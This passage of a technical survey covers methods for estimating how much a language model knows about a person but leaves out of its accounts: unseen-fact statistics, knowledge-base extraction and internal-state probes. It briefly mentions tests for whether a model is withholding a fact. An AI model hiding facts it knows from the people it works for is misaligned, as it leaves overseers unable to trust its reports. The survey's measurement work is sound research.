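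The copy that scored zero had learned the capitals. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the familiar statement produced, its score on the list form rose to 96.3%. Earlier practice brought the list form to 63.9% even when it paired capitals with the wrong countries, and to 90.0% when it covered currencies instead.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. The two results are compatible. Large commercial models have been trained on questions in every common form, and both wordings in WikiProfile were ordinary questions. Jang and colleagues trained their models on very little data. Even the better-trained copy did poorly on requests worded very differently from its training examples, answering only 16.5% correctly when the request took the form "X's capital is".

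Later training can also increase or reduce what a model recalls. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model for a specialist field cut its score on general trivia from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests used different questions from the trivia test, so the comparison doesn't prove that the lost trivia answers were still in the weights. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for correct answers it had rarely produced made it give them reliably, without adding new knowledge. An account from one version of a model may therefore leave out facts that another version states, even though both have stored them.

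### How thinking helps

Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for the least-read pages and 11 for the most-read. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for forward ones. These gains are surprising because a question about who played bass in a band has no steps to work through.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) experimented with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found two reasons why thinking helps a model recall facts. The first is the extra computation. When they replaced the model's thinking with a meaningless phrase, repeated until it was as long as the thinking, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first set, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

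The second reason is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This helped more than filler of similar length. For instance, the model first gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given the facts it had recalled about the earlier kings.

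False facts in a model's thinking can make its final answer less likely to be correct. On the first set, 41% of final answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller gap when they compared attempts at the same question.

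An account is itself a series of related facts, so early items may help a model recall later ones, and an early invention may lead to later ones. This is a conjecture, because these experiments tested single answers. It would fit the accounts from Claude Opus 4.6, which were less often empty but also less precise at the highest reasoning setting.

Further training could lower the 11% to 12% that the strongest models missed with thinking. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models trained to reason do not do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that further training can improve it. Just telling a model to think may be less effective. When Calderon and colleagues told Gemma 3 models to think, which the models had not been specially trained to do, the models more often got at least one of eight answers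 right but less often got nearly all of them right.

### A question gives a cue, but an open request does not

Each of these tests covers one fact at a time, and even the least detailed question specifies the kind of fact required. A question about Varnholt's employer supplies her name and the relation, so the model only has to find the company. A request for everything about her supplies only her name, so the model must also bring up the subject of her employer unprompted, and do the same for every other fact.

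Small changes in a cue can greatly affect what a model recalls. Jang and colleagues tried sixteen forms of request on the copy they trained only on statements. It recalled 2% of the facts when only the last word before the answer matched the training sentence, and 97% when the last four did. A model writing an account produces some of these cues itself. Once it has written "She worked for", the context is much like its training text, so starting such a sentence may be harder than completing it.

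Recall rates from direct questions therefore probably overstate how complete an account will be. At Gemini 3 Pro's recall rate of 63% for stored facts from the least-read pages, direct questions would bring out about ten of the 16 facts the model has stored about Varnholt. Her account contained eight. The six that direct questions would miss might come out with thinking or in a recognition test, or they might be detectable only in the model's internal states.

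A tester can restore part of the cue by asking about her education, employers and publications in turn, but the most unusual facts about a person may not fit any such category.

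## How can one estimate what is missing without an answer key?

Questions about education, employers and publications will miss facts outside those categories. A tester can look for such facts by making the same open request in many separate conversations, and can judge how many remain by counting how often each fact appears. If every fact about Varnholt appears in most of the replies, there are probably few others to find. If many appear in only one reply, further requests will probably bring out more.

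Ecologists face a similar problem, because a survey of animals tends to miss the rarest species. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain it with an urn of coloured balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, then estimates how likely the next ball is to have a colour that hasn't come up yet. The estimate I. J. Good published in 1953 is the share of draws so far whose colour has come up exactly once. It was based on wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used a related method to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used.

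Suppose fifty requests about one person produce 500 statements, which contain 60 distinct facts. Of these facts, 18 appear once, 10 twice, 6 three times, 4 four times and 22 more often. The chance that the next statement is a new fact is then about 18 ÷ 500, or 3.6%.

We can't tell from that chance how many facts are missing. Twelve unseen facts that each make up 0.3% of statements would account for it, and so would 360 facts that each make up 0.01%. To estimate the number, a tester also has to look at the facts that appeared two, three or four times.

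### The five steps of KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, adapted these statistics to language models. Their procedure, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. The researchers send the model the same request many times and collect the replies.
2. They check each item against an outside source and discard inventions.
3. They group different names for the same item, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
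4. They count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. From these counts, they estimate how many new items further requests would bring out.

The fifth step follows from some algebra. If a fact appears λ times, on average, in fifty replies, the chance that it is absent from the first fifty is e^−λ, and the chance that it appears in the next fifty is 1 − e^−λ. Their product, written as a series, is e^−λ × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). Apart from the alternating signs, the terms are the chances that the fact appears exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the first fifty replies. The sum over all facts is the expected number of new ones in the next fifty replies, which is the number seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on.

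This sum becomes unstable when the tester looks further ahead. For a second batch t times the size of the first, the formula multiplies the counts by t, t², t³ and so on. With t = 3, the four counts above give 54 − 90 + 162 − 324, or minus 198 new facts. *UCS* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimate to choose worked examples for a model's prompt, therefore adopts a stabilised version, as KnowSum does. KnowSum's version, the smoothed Good–Turing estimator, ignores counts above a cut-off k and shrinks the others:

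predicted new facts = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ

Here n₁ is the number of facts seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on. The weight wₛ is −(−t)ˢ times the chance of getting at least s heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 ÷ (t + 1). For the next fifty requests, t is 1, so the coin is fair, and a cut-off of k = 4 means four tosses.

| Times a fact appeared | Number of facts | Weight | Contribution |
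|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | +0.9375 | +16.875 |
| 2 | 10 | −0.6875 | −6.875 |
| 3 | 6 | +0.3125 | +1.875 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.0625 | −0.25 |

The contributions add up to about 11.6 new facts. Li and colleagues then compute what they call the seen knowledge ratio:

seen knowledge ratio = facts seen ÷ (facts seen + predicted new facts) = 60 ÷ 71.6 = 0.84

The ratio describes all fifty replies taken together. A single account containing ten of the facts would cover only about 14% of the 71.6.

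### Checking for inventions comes first

A model that makes up a medal in one reply may well make up a different one in the next, so inventions tend to appear only once, and items that appear once raise the estimate most. If 8 of the 18 single appearances were inventions, the tester has seen 52 real facts, and the ratio rises to 0.93. The predicted number of missing facts falls to about 4.1, having been almost tripled by the inventions.

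Li and colleagues counted theorems and diseases, so they could check their items against reference works. A tester has no such reference for a private person. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) lists a model's 13 statements about the cartoonist Jorge Cham. Most are correct, but the model made up his spouse. If a tester finds no trace of a claimed spouse online, the model may have invented the claim, or the search may have missed the page it came from. Keeping the claim raises the estimate and discarding it lowers the estimate, so a tester who can't decide should report both results.

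Repeating the runs offers a partial check. In their Babylon experiments, Giordano and Razniewski built a more stable collection by keeping only statements that appeared in at least three of ten runs. This probably removes many invented statements, but it also removes every real fact that appeared only once or twice, so a tester can't use what remains to estimate what is missing.

Different wordings cause a similar problem. If Varnholt is "working in Linz" in one reply and "employed in Linz" in another, a tester who counts these as separate facts will record two facts seen once each instead of one fact seen twice. In the example above, that one mistake would raise the prediction by about 2.6.

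### Theorems and diseases

Li and colleagues tested nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. They asked each one 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They estimated how many new items would appear if they made 100 times as many further requests (t = 100).

| Model | Theorems seen / estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen / estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
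| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 1,432 / 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 / 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 3B (2024) | 1,035 / 1,331 | 0.78 | 1,374 / 3,002 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 868 / 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 / 706 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 753 / 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 / 1,276 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 702 / 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 / 1,096 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 444 / 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 / 763 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 148 / 241 | 0.61 | 193 / 752 | 0.26 |
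| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 120 / 201 | 0.60 | 213 / 686 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 100 / 515 | 0.19 | 298 / 306 | 0.97 |

The paper's introduction gives a typical ratio of 20% to 50%, but many of these values are higher. The researchers also counted a wider set of mathematical concepts and a narrower set of diseases, limited to those affecting particular parts of the body. Across all four counts, 21 of the 36 ratios exceed 50%.

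Some of the estimates contradict each other. Mistral's estimated total is 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 for all diseases, which include the first group. DeepSeek's and Gemini's estimates likewise include more theorems than mathematical concepts, although theorems count as concepts. Qwen's ratio of 1.00 implies that it had no diseases left to name, but its estimate for diseases of particular body parts implies that it had 95 left.

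The likely cause is how far the estimates extrapolate. Li and colleagues tested their estimates by hiding part of the replies and predicting how many new items the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the part they used. At a hundred times the size, with the cut-off of k = 8 used for most of the models, small chance differences can change the estimate a great deal. If one disease seen three times had appeared a fourth time, the estimated total would have fallen by nearly 120.

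They chose t = 100 because the estimates stopped rising at around t = 80. But the formula's estimates level off as t grows however many facts the model has stored, because the weights approach fixed numbers, which are 4, −6, 4 and −1 when k is 4. In the fifty-request example, the prediction approaches 32 new facts.

The cut-off can even determine the ratio. If every item appeared exactly once, the formula would give a ratio of about 0.15 with k = 6, 0.12 with k = 8 and 0.10 with k = 10, for any model. The ratios were nearly the same in a separate experiment, in which Li and colleagues counted the medical keywords linked to questions that models answered correctly: 0.15 for both models with k = 6, 0.12 for five of the six with k = 8 (the sixth had 0.14) and 0.10 for the one with k = 10. These ratios are therefore very weak evidence of how much any of the models knows.

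### What the same question would eventually bring out

This estimate predicts what the same request, under the same settings, would produce if the tester kept repeating it. Even a perfect version would not give the number of stored facts, because a fact that the request never brings out doesn't affect the counts. It would miss the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced in 1,000 samples, as well as an employer that a model consistently withholds. If a model returned fifty empty lists about a person, as GPT-5.4 might for some of the people in the *Beyond Questions* tests, the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

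Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times in 30,000 requests, and the diseases it named most often appeared in nearly every reply. Its ratio of 0.97 for diseases shows that it kept giving nearly the same list. The estimated total number of diseases for the much smaller Llama 3 3B is about ten times as high, but that doesn't show that it knows ten times as many.

Changing the settings and prompts provides more direct evidence. Li and colleagues obtained higher estimated totals when they raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, let the software sample unlikely tokens, gave clearer instructions or asked for more items at a time. None of these changes adds anything to the weights, so the estimates should have stayed the same if the method measured what a model has stored.

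Results for entities are just as sensitive to how the model is asked. Giordano and Razniewski varied the range that the standard request in *Beyond Questions* gives for how many facts to expect. For GPT-5.4, the share of reference facts covered rose from 20.7% with the lowest range to 27.4%, while precision fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%. They also had models first list the kinds of fact relevant to an entity, then answer a question about each. This two-stage method raised Llama 4 Scout's F1 score from 0.114 to 0.198, but the other two models they tested did better with the single open request.

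A tester can use this sensitivity to elicit more facts by pooling replies to several kinds of request. The estimate then applies to that mix of requests, and a new kind of request could still bring out facts that the earlier ones did not.

### Is it suitable for one person?

Repeated accounts of one entity vary enough that comparing them helps estimate what is missing. Giordano and Razniewski started ten identical runs from the Babylonian king Hammurabi, and GPT-4.1-mini made between 14 and 40 statements about him per run. The longest list included all 14 statements from the shortest. For the goddess Ereshkigal, seven of the ten runs produced the same ten statements, and the longest list had 18.

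*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees that, with 500 independent draws, the simplest Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw is new will be within about 23 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. That margin is too wide to be useful for the 3.6% in the example. With the 600,000 draws of the theorem experiment, it is less than one point. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst cases, but the guarantee assumes independent draws, and the statements in an account are not independent because a model usually avoids repeating itself within a list.

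Different methods also give very different answers for the same fifty replies. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many distinct answers a model might give to one question, and includes a simple correction that works best if all answers are equally likely. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses another formula, Chao1, to judge how complete a catalogue of liturgical chants is. Chao1 gives a lower bound on the number of unseen items by squaring the number of items seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice.

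| Method | Unseen facts in the example | With the eight inventions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for equally likely facts | 2 | 1 |
| Smoothed Good–Turing, next 50 requests | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Chao1 (lower bound) | 16 | 5 |
| Smoothed Good–Turing, next 5,000 requests | 31.5 | 0.3 |

The first method gives the lowest figure because a model is much more likely to mention some facts about a person than others. It may mention someone's profession in every reply and their doctoral supervisor in one out of fifty. The last row contains an impossible result because, with the invented facts removed, the formula predicts about four new facts in the next fifty requests but less than one in the next 5,000, which include those fifty. With so few facts, it is not worth using the formula to make long-range predictions.

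Chao1 seems better suited to a single person, because it estimates only a minimum number of missing facts. If at least 16 facts have yet to appear, the 60 already seen are at most 79% of what this request can produce. With invented claims removed, the limit is 91%. The tester can calculate either limit on completeness without knowing what the missing facts are, though a lucky or unlucky batch of replies could change it considerably.

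Even this method fails when a model has stored only three or four facts about someone. All of them may appear in every reply, or one may appear once and the others never. A tester would learn more from direct questions and recognition tests.

### Extracting a whole database

Some researchers try to extract as much of a model's knowledge as they can. The GPTKB projects use the same chain of requests as the Babylon experiments but don't limit it to one topic. The model replies in three-part statements such as "Varnholt, employer, X". The first large run, with GPT-4o-mini, produced 101 million statements in 27 hours for $3,500. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did the same with GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5* and obtained 100 million statements for $14,000.

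*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a third run, with GPT-5.1. It began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, took 70 days and 47.7 million calls to the models, and cost $6,992. It produced 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. In a hand-checked sample of 200 statements, 94.5% were true. The researchers estimate that 36.8% of the entities are missing from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, so the model can name many things that an outside reference list would not contain.

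GPT-5.1's total is a little over a third of GPT-4.1's, but that doesn't mean it knows less. One difference is that Hu and colleagues merged duplicates as they went, which reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. They also attached a short description to each entity to separate those that share a name. This separation also matters when checking an account of a person, since an account of someone with a common name may combine the lives of several people.

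The size of an entry depends heavily on the model. Giordano and colleagues ran the same small extraction on Babylon with eight models, and the average number of statements per entity ranged from 10 for Llama 3.3 70B to 106 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They did not check how many of the statements were true, so the longer entries may not contain more knowledge.

These databases record one account per entity, so they don't show how often each fact would recur in repeated accounts. At the average cost of the GPT-5.1 run, fifty accounts of one person would cost about 22 cents, but generating the whole database fifty times would cost about $350,000.

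A database has an advantage over repeated requests about a single person because a tester can search it for mentions of that person under other entries. The search tool in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) covers every statement in the collection. A tester could use it to look for Varnholt in a medal's list of winners, for example, and so recover facts that the model recalls when asked about the medal but not when asked about Varnholt. This would add little for most entities, because 55.6% of them occur only once in the collection. Hu and colleagues also expect that many facts about obscure entities are missing.

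## Do internal states hold facts that the model never states?

Repeated requests and extracted databases can only reveal facts that a model states at least once. A tester with white-box access can use a probe to look for the rest in the model's internal states.

### How a probe works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has stored that Varnholt took her doctorate in Graz. They give the model the question "Where did Varnholt take her doctorate?" with the answer "Graz" and copy the internal state at the answer's last token. In Llama 3.1 8B, that state is a list of 4,096 numbers for each of 32 layers. A linear probe multiplies each number from one layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimated probability that the answer is correct.

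The tester trains the probe on other questions, for which they already have the answers. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical method. Each question comes with one correct answer and one wrong answer, preferably one the model itself has given. The researchers train a probe on each layer and keep the one that best separates right from wrong answers on a further set of questions. Training the probes doesn't change the language model.

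If most of the right answers in the training data come from questions the model can answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't, the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the subject at all. That won't help it choose between Graz and Vienna. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probes on 2,000 questions that each model had answered correctly at temperature zero, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the test, so that a probe could not learn the test facts during training.

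### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues' measure of knowledge, K, allows for several correct wordings by pairing every correct answer to a question with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers about Varnholt's doctorate make six pairs. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model gives it | Probe's score |
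|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | Yes | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Vienna | No | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| University of Graz | Yes | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Linz | No | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Innsbruck | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Output probability ranks "University of Graz" below "Vienna" but orders the other five pairs correctly, so its K is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. The probe orders all six pairs correctly, so its K is 1.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score also uses the computation behind them. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. One fact, like Varnholt's doctorate, can't establish this. No experiment can try every external score either. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model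 calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

Under this definition, knowledge can be absent from a model's text without being hidden. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, yet its writing expressed no more doubt about unfamiliar subjects than about familiar ones. Because perplexity is calculated from output probabilities, the difference in perplexity would count as external knowledge.

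### Answers missing from 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions, each about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another language model grade them. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, and in those cases they added it to the candidate answers.

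One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 | 0.375 |
| Same, adjusted for length | 2 | 0.25 |
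| Probability of calling the answer correct | 5 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 | 1 |

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first, with a score of 0.465. "Volvo" scored 0.08. A tester who had tried either answer alone, with a cut-off of 0.5, would have rejected it. The evidence that Gemma had stored the fact is that both answers scored higher than "BMW", which scored 0.024.

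The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, so a K of 0.50 with the best external score would be 0.70 with the probe. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was much better at checking answers than at producing them.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked a true answer first even though the model never gave that answer in any sample. The share falls to 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes only questions where no sample was correct in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. A model's account of what it knows would almost certainly leave these facts out.

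The researchers also used the probe to choose one answer from the 1,000. Accuracy was 23.7%, up from 21.2% when the model answered at temperature zero. It rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the missing true answers to the candidates, so most of the possible gain depended on them supplying the answer.

### Estimating knowledge from a name alone

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) describes KEEN, a probe that needs no candidate answers. It predicts the share of common questions about an entity that a model would answer correctly. Gottesman and Geva gave models a short neutral phrase ending in the entity's name, then averaged the internal states at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. KEEN makes its prediction from this average.

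They trained and tested it on 3,472 entities with about five questions each, using separate entities for testing. Across six models, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' actual accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match. For Wikipedia page views, the correlation was 0.25 to 0.32. A second version predicted the share of true claims in biographies written by a model, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

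This is close to what someone checking an account needs, which is an estimate of how much the model knows that doesn't depend on having a list of the facts. Suppose a tester has ten standard questions about a person's life, and the probe predicts that the model could answer six of them about Varnholt. If the model's account of her answers only two, it has probably left out about four facts it could have supplied. The probe can't identify those facts, as Gottesman and Geva acknowledge. Nor does it estimate how many facts the model knows beyond the standard questions.

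The estimate for any one person is rough, because a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 means the predictions account for only a third to a half of the variation between entities. KEEN also tended to overestimate the models' knowledge of entities they knew little about. For an obscure person, the tester might therefore conclude that an account has gaps when it already includes everything the model knows.

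Gottesman and Geva trained a model further on paragraphs about one entity at a time. Its answers about other entities got worse, but the KEEN probe's scores for those entities barely changed. For 85 of them, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers then copied the internal states for each name from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers between. On average, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. This showed that the facts were still in the model and that its later layers had been keeping them out of its answers.

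That experiment is stronger evidence than any probe score, because a probe can show that internal states contain information but not that the model can use it. In the experiment, the model itself produced the answers once the researchers changed the route. The result also suggests why researchers use probes to check whether unlearning has removed a fact.

Later work has refined these methods. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) helps explain why a name is enough. It found information about an entity at the name's own tokens from the earliest layers, long before that information influences the answer. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained probes on the last token of a name to tell real entities from invented ones. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found internal signals that indicate, before the model answers, whether it will recall an individual fact correctly.

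Testers with only black-box access can't examine internal states, so they need a substitute. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) makes one open-ended request per person, with enough context to separate people who share a name, and gives credit only for specific facts that the context did not supply. The request is open-ended because a question about a single fact would score zero if the model knew the person for something else. This method measures recognition through what the model states, so it would miss any knowledge the model doesn't state.

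### Knowing a name and knowing a fact

A strong signal at a name may show only that the model associates many things with it. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly complete a sentence about where he studied and then use the same link to give Chicago as his birthplace. The researchers divided wrong answers into two groups by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer drew on something the model associated with the subject.

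They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each group of wrong ones. The results for Llama 3 8B are AUC values, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the detector sees | Wrong answers unconnected with the subject | Wrong answers drawn from associations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
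| Internal state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A high score at Varnholt's name would be a reason to keep asking the model about her, but some of its answers could be mistaken associations.

Page views, a public statistic, separate correct answers from unconnected errors nearly as well as the model's internal state does, which weakens the case for name probes. Gottesman and Geva found a much weaker relationship with page views in most of their tests, but their main comparison used raw counts. On a logarithmic scale, page views almost matched KEEN in one of the biography tests, at 0.65 against 0.66. A probe that mostly detects fame adds little to what a tester could look up, and it would be least informative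 about private individuals, who all have about the same number of page views.

### Could someone outside the model do as well?

A long-standing worry about probes is that they learn the task themselves instead of detecting an answer the model has already worked out. The usual control, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise. Gekhman and colleagues' probes were linear and were not trained on the test facts, so memorising is an unlikely explanation for their results. But a probe could still rely on patterns unrelated to stored facts.

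Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model such as Llama would answer correctly. The probes used either that model's own internal states or those of another model reading the same question. For two of the three models, the other model's states worked about as well on factual questions. One reason is that any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that detects which questions are hard for one model will also do well on the other.

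The researchers then looked only at the questions on which the two models differed. A model's own states did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but gave no advantage in mathematics. So a model's own states provide some unique information about factual recall, but much less than the probe's overall accuracy would suggest. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) is consistent with this, since its predictors can predict whether a language model knows a fact without querying the model about it.

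These results weaken claims based on predicting success across many questions more than they weaken K. K compares answers to the same question, so detecting that the question is hard doesn't help a probe, but an answer's wording still can. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe that chose among four answers to each question. The probe picked a correct answer in 34 of 39 cases, while a selector that used only features such as length and whether the answer was complete did so in 35.

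Gekhman and colleagues report no control of that kind. In their training data, every correct answer exactly matched the wording in the reference database, while every wrong one was sampled at high temperature. A probe trained on this data might score neat, database-style names higher, which would favour the reference answers the researchers added later. This probably explains little of the result, because many of the wrong candidates, like "BMW", are just as neat. Still, a baseline given only the wording would have been easy to run.

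### Is the knowledge already in the output?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. They asked models whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of statements, and half did. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered yes every time, yet a probe could separate valid conclusions from invalid ones very well.

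The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" could also distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. The model always favoured "yes", but more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, without any use of internal states.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy when limited to yes or no | AUC from yes/no scores | AUC from probe |
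|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage nearly disappears in the larger models. If the same were true for facts about people, a tester with access to token probabilities could learn almost as much as one with full white-box access.

A bias towards "yes" that affects all candidate answers equally doesn't change their order, so it can't lower K, the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. One of Gekhman and colleagues' external scores, the probability of calling an answer correct, ranks answers in the same order as the yes/no difference would. A probe trained on the internal states still beat that score in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Internal states may hold more unstated information when a model recalls an obscure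 fact than when it judges an argument whose premises are all in the prompt.

Part of that gap may come from how Gekhman and colleagues asked the question, though. Their models had to choose between the letters A for correct and B for incorrect. When Villuri and colleagues replaced yes and no with arbitrary letters, some of the larger models' scores reversed. With one order of options, the 4-billion-weight model had an AUC of 0.03, so it almost always favoured the wrong letter. The A/B check didn't fail this badly for Gekhman and colleagues, since it gave their best external score, but a better-worded check might have narrowed the gap.

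Villuri and colleagues also measured how much of the probe's performance came from plausibility. The probe reached an AUC of 0.962 with the premises and still reached 0.817 without them. A tester could run the same kind of control on Varnholt by replacing her name with another Austrian chemist's. If Graz still ranked first, the probe would be responding to where Austrian chemists tend to study. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing relations like marriage, which seldom have an obvious guess.

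### Each probe has a narrow range

*Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2025) found that internal states contain information about whether an answer is true, but that a probe trained on one skill doesn't work for others. Servedio et al. (2025) object that many of the studies behind such claims used artificial statements, so the results may not hold for text that models write themselves.

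Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show in *Correctness Is a Direction* how easily a probe can fail outside its training conditions. They averaged the difference between the internal states for right and wrong answers over just fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. On multiple-choice science questions, this score beat the probability of the answer's text in all five models tested. That probability is only one kind of external score, however, and it was not the best one in Gekhman and colleagues' study.

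The same directions did not help choose among freely written answers to trivia questions. Using them to pick one of five answers gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's answer at temperature zero. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in format, because the training answers were short and the trivia answers were often full sentences.

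A tester checking an account of Varnholt would therefore need a separate probe for each kind of fact, trained on people whose details are known and on answers in the same form. This is practical for employers and universities, but much harder for a lawsuit or a family quarrel, because there may be no suitable set of examples.

### Someone has to suggest the fact

Even a perfect probe of this kind would measure recognition, which is easier than recall and lasts longer. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and then trained them on unrelated ones. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. After such training, a model's account could be much shorter than before, even though the model would still confirm many of the facts it no longer included.

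A recognition test can also confirm an answer that has since been replaced. Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on sentences that replaced an old answer with a new one. The models then produced only the new answer but accepted both when asked to check them. If Varnholt had changed jobs, a recognition test might confirm both companies without showing which was current. Davidson and colleagues tested their models with ordinary questions, but *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) shows that internal states can also carry two answers. One set of probes recovered the correct option, another recovered the option the model was about to choose, and the two often differed.

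A complete account of what the model knows includes a company name that the model can confirm but not produce on its own. Such a name is less exposed than one the model might mention to a stranger, because the stranger would have to suggest it first.

The tester also has to suggest the correct answer. Testing every possible answer is seldom feasible, and longer lists bring more false matches. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a question about marriage has some 8.2 billion candidates. Suppose a probe scores Varnholt's true employer above 99% of wrong companies. In a list of 10,000 companies, about 100 wrong ones would still score higher. In a list of 100, only about one would, but the tester must first have a reason to include the right company. The concealed information test, which looks for signs that a model is withholding a fact, also requires the tester to include the right answer.

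## Can withholding be told from ignorance?

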